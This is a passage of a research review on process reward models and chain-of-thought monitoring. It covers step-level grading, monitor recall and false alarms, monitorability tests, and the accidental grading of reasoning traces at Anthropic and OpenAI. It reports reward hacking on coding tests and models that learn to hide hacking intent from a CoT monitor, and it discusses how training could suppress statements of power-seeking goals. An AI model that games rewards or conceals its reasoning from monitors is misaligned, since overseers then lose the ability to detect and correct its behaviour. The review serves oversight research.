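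Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the right baseline is the large PRM's label for the whole solution or a final-answer check. They prefer the PRM's label, because they think MATH has unusually many solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a final-answer check would mark as correct, but they leave the choice to readers. The right baseline depends on the question being asked. The PRM's label already takes every step into account, so the comparison they prefer isolates the value of knowing where the first mistake is. A developer who has an answer key and is deciding whether to pay for step labels should compare them with final-answer checks, which cost almost nothing.

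The study is limited as evidence about reasoning in two ways. It counted a selected solution as correct if the final answer was right, so unlike Uesato's study, it did not measure how often solutions with right answers contained bad steps. It also used the PRM only to select solutions, not to train the generator.

### The safety argument

Some of the early interest in grading steps came from people worried about the safety of advanced AI. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* mentions that Holden Karnofsky, who discussed the idea as a way to align such systems, got it mainly from Paul Christiano. The best-known statement of the idea is Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), the body of Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay "Supervise process, not outcomes".

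According to the essay, developers train on a substitute they can measure, such as users' ratings, because they can't fully specify the results they want. The substitute can't fully distinguish good results from ones that only look good. As systems become more capable, training will favour whatever raises the measure most easily, which may be tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution. If people instead approve each step because they understand why it is the right thing to do, nobody has to measure the result, so the system has no measure to game. Ought adds that for many important questions, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, nobody can collect outcomes in time to train on them.

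Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its own, later changes in the users' preferences don't affect the reward for the earlier action, so training gives the assistant no incentive to nudge them. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* gives a newer name for this approach, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The system is trained to maximise only the approval of its current step, while the person giving approval considers the long-term effects.

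Safety measures often make a system perform worse, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that rewarding the steps of a solution improved performance, at least in mathematics, and hoped that this would encourage developers to adopt the method.

However, step labels meet only part of Ought's conditions. Ought had in mind systems built from separate parts whose jobs people understand, with as little hidden computation as possible. In a review of medical research, for example, one part might search for papers and another might check whether each paper reports a randomised trial. In the experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI, one large network wrote all the steps and could use computations it had not written down. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning happens inside the network and that the written steps do not necessarily represent it.

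In mathematics, it may not matter much whether the written steps reflect the network's real reasons. If each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, the conclusion is true even if the network guessed it first and found the proof afterwards. A process reward model (PRM) that caught every bad step would protect users from faulty proofs without revealing anything about how the network reached its answer.

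In most decisions, true statements can support a choice without having led to it. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's example of a user choosing between two flights, a model influenced by a passing remark about one airline could write that the other flight is cheaper and arrives earlier. A grader should approve both statements if they are true, even though the remark may have decided the choice. Step supervision removes the incentive to reach a good result through written steps that people would reject, but the model still has an incentive to leave such steps out of the text. Step supervision could even strengthen that incentive, because a grader can only mark down what the model writes.

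### Labels from repeated attempts

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with automatic labels that require only the correct final answer to each problem. To label a step, they have a language model, called the completer, continue the solution from that step several times. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

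The method labeled about 440,000 solutions. Wang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the resulting PRM to reward each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an ORM's score as the reward raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 steps from GSM8K themselves. The hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations per step, but became less accurate with more continuations because a wrong step can still lead to the right answer if the completer corrects the mistake or makes another that cancels it. A wrong step gets a label of 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. If 10% of continuations from a wrong step succeed, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four continuations and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight.

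Soft labels avoid this problem, but a correct step still gets a low label if the remaining steps are too hard for the completer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, while the fraction of successful continuations estimates whether the solution will succeed later.

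### Finding the first mistake

This matters most where wrong steps often lead to right answers, as they do on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise look for the first mistake in 3,400 solutions written by open language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had at least one wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. This increase with difficulty justifies Uesato's caution about school maths.

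The labelling was hard even for these experts. The researchers gave them reference solutions because the experts hesitated without them. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the up to five experts who labelled a solution agreed on where the first mistake was.

Zheng and colleagues then tested how well models could find the same mistakes. Their F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't do well by approving or rejecting everything. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 out of 100, and a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI with no special training for the task, scored 87.9 when asked to find the first error. Unlike a PRM, which scores a step immediately, a reasoning model can work through the step before judging it. *PRMBench* (2025),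 a larger test with 83,456 step labels, also found that PRMs could only partly detect faulty steps.

Zhang and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, compared three sources of labels by training PRMs from the same base model. They tested how well each PRM could find the first mistake on ProcessBench, and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
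|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM that was best at finding mistakes was the worst at choosing answers, though the differences in the last column are small. A majority vote got 66.2%, more than any of the PRMs. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N selection gives credit for any right answer, so a PRM can do well on it while giving high scores to bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. They also found that many existing PRMs had shifted from checking the process towards checking the outcome, giving their lowest score to the step that states the final answer.

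This complicates a result in *Math-Shepherd*, which reported that a PRM trained on its automatic labels beat one trained on PRM800K on MATH. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 rather than the kind of model they were testing. But they compared the two by best-of-N selection, which can favour completion labels even when they are worse at identifying mistakes.

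To address this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the completions and another language model pointed to the same first mistake. This removed about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest found mistakes about as well as one trained on the full dataset with the language model's labels.

### Training against a step scorer

A process reward model learns to approximate a person's judgement, so it gives some bad solutions high scores. The more solutions there are to select from, the more likely they are to include one of these. In Wang and colleagues' tests, selection with a 7-billion-parameter reward model became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, while selection with a 70-billion-parameter one kept improving.

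Reinforcement learning is riskier because it trains the generator to produce whatever scores well. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, for example, three useful steps scoring 0.9 each total 2.7, while ten restatements of the question scoring 0.99 each total 9.9. Lightman and colleagues had a similar but harmless problem when they collected their first labels. Labellers picked acceptable steps one at a time, and some solutions became long runs of sensible remarks that made little progress.

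*Math-Shepherd* suggests that a PRM can become less useful as a model trains on its scores. Before reinforcement learning, selecting Mistral-7B's solutions with the PRM beat a majority vote by 3.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH. After the model was trained on the PRM's scores, the lead shrank to 1.0 point on GSM8K, and on MATH the PRM did 1.2 points worse than the vote. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the PRM being too weak to supervise the improved model. The model may also have learned to make mistakes that the PRM misses. The results don't show which explanation is right, but under either one the developer would need to retrain the PRM.

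DeepSeek had experience with step rewards, since several of the *Math-Shepherd* researchers worked there, but it did not use them for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define a step outside neatly formatted mathematics. It is also hard to establish whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. A learned process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

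For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek instead rewarded the model for correct answers, which a program could check, and for using the right format. These rewards were enough to raise the accuracy of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a demanding American maths competition.

The published evidence doesn't fully support the word "inevitably." The paper documents reward hacking with a different learned scorer, which rated the helpfulness of general answers. It also accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and says that the failures it reports don't prove the method can't work. Its main objection is that the benefit was too small to justify the overhead in large-scale training.

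DeepSeek did, however, reward R1's reasoning directly for its language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. This additional reward equaled the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance, and it did not assess whether the steps were sound. Rewarding final answers doesn't check the steps either, and Zheng and colleagues see the many flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench as a limitation of training that way.

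### Whether step labels are needed

R1's success raised the question of whether step labels contain anything that a model can't learn from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this mathematically. They assume that each step has a true reward and that the learner sees only the total, R, for each solution. The learner can still estimate the step rewards by choosing the function r̂ that minimises

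Σ (r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − R)²

over all the solutions, where H is the number of steps. Suppose a solution made of steps A and B earns 2 points, and one made of A and C earns 1. Nobody has scored the steps individually, but B must be worth one point more than C.

Jia and colleagues proved that if r̂ is used to predict the average total reward of some new model, the error is at most of the order of

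H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n),

where n is the number of solutions, M the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. C compares the new model with the data: it is the largest factor by which the new model takes any particular step more often than the model that produced the data. If C is moderate, learning from totals needs more data than learning from step rewards, but only by a factor that grows as a power of H. Earlier analyses had suggested that the factor could grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from shortcomings of the training algorithms.

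The theorem doesn't settle the argument about reasoning, because it assumes that the total reflects the true value of every step. A final-answer check gives full marks to the solution with "2 days in a day". Training on such marks alone gives a model no signal to assign that step a low reward, since it led to the right answer. Outcomes can therefore replace step labels if the goal is more right answers, but if the goal is reasoning that people would accept, they can do so only where right answers come from such reasoning. On GSM8K they often did, which is probably why Uesato's ORM learned to check steps. The ProcessBench figures suggest that this is much less common on olympiad problems.

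A second theorem concerns labels like Math-Shepherd's, which use the fraction of successful continuations to estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step with this chance can produce a worse model, whereas the change in the chance, called the advantage, is a suitable reward. If a step restates the question and the chance of success stays at 0.75, the step earns 0.75 when the reward is the chance and 0 when it is the advantage. A mistake that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.25 has an advantage of −0.5. Rewarding the advantage therefore removes the benefit of padding, although it still rewards a wrong step that makes the right answer more likely.

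### Grading whole proofs

Rewarding correct answers doesn't help train a model to write proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. To train a model for this task, DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. One model writes a proof, and another, the verifier, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, which is used as the reward. The verifier grades the proof as a whole, so nobody has to define what counts as a step.

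The verifier learned from proofs that experts had scored. This brought back the original problem, because the verifier could earn its reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that the proof didn't have. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real, and made the result part of the verifier's reward. Using a great deal of computation per problem, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously difficult competition for university students.

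## Reading reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour

People can also read a model's reasoning steps as evidence of what it is doing, without grading them to improve its reasoning. Tamera Lanham proposed this in August 2022 under the name "externalized reasoning oversight", a year before she and her colleagues published their tests of cutting and altering chains of thought. She suggested making models write out their reasoning and checking the text for thoughts people would reject, such as plans to deceive someone or gain power.

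For the plan to work, researchers needed tests of whether the written reasoning leads to the answer, developers needed models that pass those tests, and somebody had to oversee the reasoning. Lanham saw two ways to oversee it. A program could read the reasoning before the model acts and block the action if it finds something wrong, or developers could train the model on people's approval of its reasoning. She was wary of the training because it might teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

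One early reader objected that an AI system could do great harm without any bad thoughts, just as people have driven many species to extinction by clearing land or spraying crops, without intending to. An overseer would have to work out the consequences of the system's plans without the system's help, since it wouldn't have considered them. Lanham accepted this and replied that she was addressing only the dangers that come from reasoning people would disapprove of.

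### The decision to hide o1's reasoning

Two years later, OpenAI adopted part of this idea when it introduced the reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or to please users.

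Reasoning that nobody has trained to be acceptable may contain things a company would rather not publish. OpenAI therefore hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users a summary written by the model. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training their models on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds software on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

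Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI reports that teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them made the model much harder to trick into breaking them. OpenAI does not explain how this differs from training the chain of thought to comply with policy.

### What a monitor does

A CoT monitor is usually another language model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a typical one. METR gave an agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands) a main task and an unrelated side task. The monitor received a description of the main task, an instruction to look for anything else the agent might be doing, and a transcript of the run. The transcript always included the agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning.

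The monitor then estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the run deserved a flag. METR set the threshold for each pair of monitor and agent so that 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only the main task, would exceed it. For one pair the threshold was 0.12, so a run that scored 0.03 was not flagged. Korbak and colleagues note that when a monitor flags something in real use, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone look more closely.

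With GPT-5 as the agent, METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks when they saw only the actions and 80% when they also saw the reasoning. In its summary, METR reports a gain of over 50 percentage points, which doesn't match these figures. The reasoning helped less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because the monitors nearly always caught the model anyway. The monitors often noticed a side task and described it accurately, but then judged it not suspicious enough to flag.

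A monitor's recall is the share of bad runs it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent runs it flags. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 80 of the bad runs, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Somebody who checks all 575 flagged runs will find misbehaviour in about one in seven.

A higher threshold might reduce the false alarm rate to 1% and recall to 60%. Only 159 runs would then need checking, and more than a third of them would be bad, but 40 bad runs would go undetected instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on how much work each flag creates. Korbak and colleagues point out that many false alarms are tolerable if the response takes little work, such as having the model try again.

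Many studies combine the two rates into one score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate).

The monitor in the example scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 at the lower threshold and 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.59 at the higher one. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average. The score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is. If one run in a hundred is bad, even the monitor that scores 0.76 is wrong on about six of every seven runs it flags.

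### When the monitor's verdict becomes a reward

The best-known experiment on CoT monitoring is reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. Flaws in the set-up let the model pass without solving the task, for instance by making the test program stop before running the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

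Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for these hacks. It caught 60% of them from the monitored model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The reasoning helped so much because it often included explicit statements of intent, such as "Let's hack". Without such a statement, it can be hard to tell whether a line of code that ends a program early is a hack or has an innocent purpose.

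The researchers also tried using the monitor to stop the hacking. They made its verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost reward when the monitor found signs of hacking in its reasoning. A limited amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model still hacked at a significant rate but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning, so the monitor missed it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites the study as evidence that models might learn to obscure their reasoning in realistic conditions.

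This can happen because the penalty applies only to what the monitor detects, while hacking is still rewarded. Suppose that passing the tests adds 1 point and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1. On a task the model can't solve, an honest attempt scores 0. Hacking the tests and writing about it also scores 0, but hacking them without writing about it scores 1. Pruthi's attention penalty had the same gap, since the network could satisfy it and keep using gender.

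Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. Developers who follow this advice give up some of the improvement from such training, a loss the paper called a "monitorability tax". Baker and colleagues thought this loss might be worth accepting because it is hard to tell when a model's reasoning has stopped being informative. A developer who trains against the monitor sees fewer flags whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has only stopped writing about it.

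### Why traces are informative, and why that may not last

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published a position paper on monitoring models' reasoning. They came from competing companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), universities, non-profit groups and the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that monitoring is worth investing in because current models' reasoning is often informative, and that developers could easily lose this benefit through choices made for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

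Traces can be informative because a model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks (necessity) and tends to do so on easier ones anyway (propensity). Necessity is the better basis for safety, since a model cannot drop reasoning that it needs. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, are probably hard enough to need written reasoning for now. Propensity still helps to catch some misbehaviour, but a clean trace on an easy task is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

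Schulz turns the point about necessity into an argument a developer could use to show that a system is safe. The developer would first show that the model cannot carry out a particular dangerous act without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning that leads to it. The argument would still hold if the rest of the text were incomplete or invented.

Ordinary training gives a further reason to expect frank reasoning. Developers reward a model's answers for looking helpful and harmless, so the model has an incentive to keep bad intentions out of them. If developers don't score the reasoning, training doesn't directly push the model to hide those intentions there, so the trace can include what the answer leaves out. A trace may also show that a model has recognised a safety test as a test, or that it failed a task because of a bug in the test rather than a lack of ability.

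Korbak and colleagues describe four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning traces. As developers do more training that rewards only results, the traces could drift away from readable English, because that reward doesn't favour readability. Developers might grade the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or politer. Training that shapes the answers could also change the reasoning, since the same network writes both. And new designs might let a model reason at length internally, in numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor with nothing to read.

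Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and use them when deciding what to train and deploy. For example, if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version. They present these as considerations to weigh, not absolute rules, and accept that grading the reasoning could be justified if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor. They also want monitoring to supplement other safety methods.

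They take no position on whether users should see the reasoning. Publishing it would let users report problems, but would also give the company a reason to train it to look respectable. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, declines to recommend publication, though it repeats most of the paper's advice. This supports OpenAI's decision not to show users o1's raw reasoning. The brief's advice not to train reasoning to "look nice" is qualified by "all else equal", so companies are not bound to follow it.

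Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* is more specific about new designs. It proposes that companies report how many steps in a row their models can take without writing anything readable, and that outsiders verify the reports. The reports would cover unreleased models that are at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. The verifiers wouldn't need to see the designs, because they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

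### Three kinds of test

Following this advice requires a way to measure monitorability. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of 13 tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property can be a kind of misbehaviour or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a hint.

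The definition covers both the model and its monitor, so a low score can mean that the reasoning lacks the information or that the monitor failed to use it. A stronger monitor helps only in the second case. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors mostly missed reward hacking by models trained on a faulty reward, and a more capable monitor raised two average scores by only 0.09 and 0.12.

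Guan's tests are of three types. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. This builds on the hint experiments that Turpin and others had used to study faithfulness. A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem. If the model gets the answer right, it must have used one of these solutions, and the monitor has to identify which. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of the tests and shows the monitor the reasoning but not the final answer.

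Intervention tests are awkward to score because nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the intervention if it would not have occurred otherwise, but each run happens only once, either with the hint or without it. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with one. Of 100 runs with the hint, 80 end in B, and at least 60 of those must be due to the hint. There is no way to tell which 60. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the score

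min(share of the B runs that the monitor attributes to the hint / R, 1),

where R is the smallest share that the hint can have caused, here 60/80 = 0.75. A monitor that attributes 30 of the 80 runs to the hint scores 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. One that attributes 60 or more gets full marks, even if it picked the wrong ones. Guan's tests give the monitor the same benefit of the doubt when they calculate recall, though they also penalise false alarms.

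OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that in almost every test the monitor did much better with the reasoning than with the actions and answers alone. One exception was Scruples, a test concerning reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax, though Baker and colleagues used the term for a different drawback.

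Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, could also give a monitor more information. Most of the extra information was in the reasoning the model wrote before replying. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open …* (2026) reports several weaknesses found by running the public versions of the tests. Intervention tests need questions on which the hint reliably changes the answer, but only two to six of 500 maths problems consistently qualified, depending on the model. Because different problems qualify for different models, comparing the models' scores is risky. Process tests can measure recall but not false alarms, and a model's valid solution counts as a monitoring failure if the experts hadn't listed it.

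One outcome-property test had a subtler flaw because it could treat valid solutions as cheating. It sets programming tasks with limits that are supposed to be impossible to meet, so a model that passes is assumed to have cheated. A length limit is calculated by reducing the length of a known solution. One solution had 1,317 characters, which gave a limit of 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program in 93. The test would have counted the monitor as wrong for not reporting this program as cheating. On tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the researchers counted only hacks for which the model had no good justification.

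They still regard outcome-property tests as the most useful type, because only these concern misbehaviour. A model that reports which hint or theorem it used may be good at showing its work in general, but its reasoning might still not reveal sabotage. OpenAI acknowledges that as models misbehave less often in tests, researchers will have fewer bad runs to measure monitors on and will have to rely more on tests of harmless behaviour.

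### Legibility and coverage

Guan's tests require many runs and a separate monitor for each property. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a less demanding method, in which a language model grades a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, which has to be in the language of the question. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. The two are independent, so a chain in Chinese that answers an English question can have full coverage and no legibility, while a clear chain that skips the hard part can be fully legible with poor coverage.

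The evaluation uses only hard problems, which the model probably can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and only correct answers, because a confused model may write confusing text without hiding anything. The grader was tested on good chains of thought that had been damaged in known ways. Encoding the text lowered the legibility score, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score.

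All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested did very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest scores, 97.3% and 95.3%. These scores are so close to the maximum that they are little use for comparing current models, but a later model that scored 70% would stand out. Emmons and colleagues intend the measure to give this kind of early warning. They don't claim that it would expose a model that was trying to deceive the grader.

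Coverage also doesn't require a complete account of what influenced the model. A chain that justifies a choice of flight by price and arrival time would deserve the top score, because a user could reach the same choice from those reasons, even if an unmentioned remark about the airline had swayed the model.

### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Emmons and colleagues credit Baker and colleagues with arguing that researchers should study monitorability instead of faithfulness. Monitorability is easier to test because researchers can compare a monitor's verdicts with what the model did, but they can't fully observe the computation that a faithful trace would have to match. Many papers still treat evidence of one as progress towards the other. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues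 against this practice, using two experiments on open models.

In one study, Li and colleagues examined the model DeepSeek-14B as it looked for security flaws in computer code. They found a pattern in its internal activity that tracked whether its reasoning identified a flaw. Erasing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while erasing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests that the written step was somewhat connected to the computation behind the answer, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

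They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had all the information it needed: the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline on two larger models, and across the three models tested it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

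In one of these, DeepSeek-14B wrote that text containing null characters would overflow the memory set aside for copying it. All three jurors accepted this explanation, which was plausible but wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A human expert given the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human grades (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

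The jury's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. A developer who blamed unfaithful reasoning might try to make the traces longer or more explicit, when the weak point was the monitor. The experiment is less informative about catching misbehaviour, because the jury was judging the quality of technical work. On the simpler question of whether an analysis was correct, the jury did slightly better than the baseline, though not significantly.

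In the other experiment, a remark that an expert favoured a wrong option led DeepSeek-14B to change some of its answers, and a monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers. But the researchers tried seven times to find a specific part of the network responsible for the effect and failed, so they could not check whether the reasoning reflected it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's task was a weak test of reading traces. The monitor knew the correct answers, and a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have got all 22 right.

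Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 is a simpler example. The account misdescribes how Claude added the numbers, but a monitor could still rely on it to check whether Claude was doing addition. Whether a trace is good enough depends on what it is being monitored for, so Li and colleagues want researchers to state which property they are claiming and which links between computation, trace, answer and monitor they have tested.

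Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors than their jury. But once a monitor may be better than people at a task, agreement with human grades can no longer show that it is right. For security flaws, they suggest running the reported attack to see whether it works.

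## How training changes what a reasoning trace shows

A monitor can use only what a model writes, and training can change that even when nobody intends it to. If developers reward the trace, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers the reward, as it did when Baker and colleagues penalised signs of hacking. Rewarding only the final output can have a similar effect, because the same network writes both. Developers also choose between finished training runs, and if they reject runs where they see misbehaviour, they may keep one that misbehaves without writing about it. A more capable model can also solve harder problems without writing anything down, which leaves less to read even if nobody has graded its traces.

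### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can avoid rewarding traces by keeping them away from whatever computes the reward. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had sometimes failed to do this.

A technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's traces, apparently because its staff were unclear about whether they wanted to avoid this.

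The AI safety organization Redwood Research is mainly worried that the errors recurred. If a company can't be sure that its training went to plan, outsiders have less reason to trust its safety tests. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random hundred contains none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error 99% of the time. A better test for rare errors is to alter only the trace in an episode and see whether the reward changes. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models didn't rely much on their traces, so the incidents may not be typical of its work.

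The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this pressure off its models. OpenAI later reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated search had found cases in its own training where a grader (a language model that scores transcripts) could see the reasoning. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the smaller or faster "mini" and "Instant" models, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts.

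OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The models' results on Guan's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it deliberately graded traces in further experiments, the properties it measured changed little at the amounts of training it tried.

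Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had caused. Its remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. OpenAI compared graders that saw the trace with graders that didn't, and the two groups had slightly different prompts. If a change of prompt alone makes graders disagree on 3% of transcripts, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect of seeing the trace.

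Redwood describes how a small effect could matter. In its example, the model writes that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and the grader marks down only those. That is about 15 transcripts in every million used in training (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop writing such things, and Guan's tests would not detect the change because the rest of its reasoning would stay the same. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. A monitor would probably still catch such a model planning a harmful act, but the developers would have lost their evidence that it had bad goals.

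It is hard to say how much grading this would take. Leading companies train their models so extensively that even a tiny share of that training may exceed all the training in a typical experiment on the subject, and they keep the amounts secret. Redwood adds that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out.

### When a reward on the trace does harm

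Grading a trace does not always make it less informative. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to predict the effect before training starts. The method divides the reward into two parts, one for the output and one for the trace, and bases its prediction on whether the two are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict.

The rewards for the output and the trace conflict when the reasoning that leads to a good output lowers the trace's reward. In one of Kaufmann's experiments, a model has to keep track of a coin through a series of flips while being penalized for long traces. Writing down each state helps the model answer correctly, but every word reduces its reward. The model ends up using abbreviations that no longer show unambiguously what it is reasoning about.

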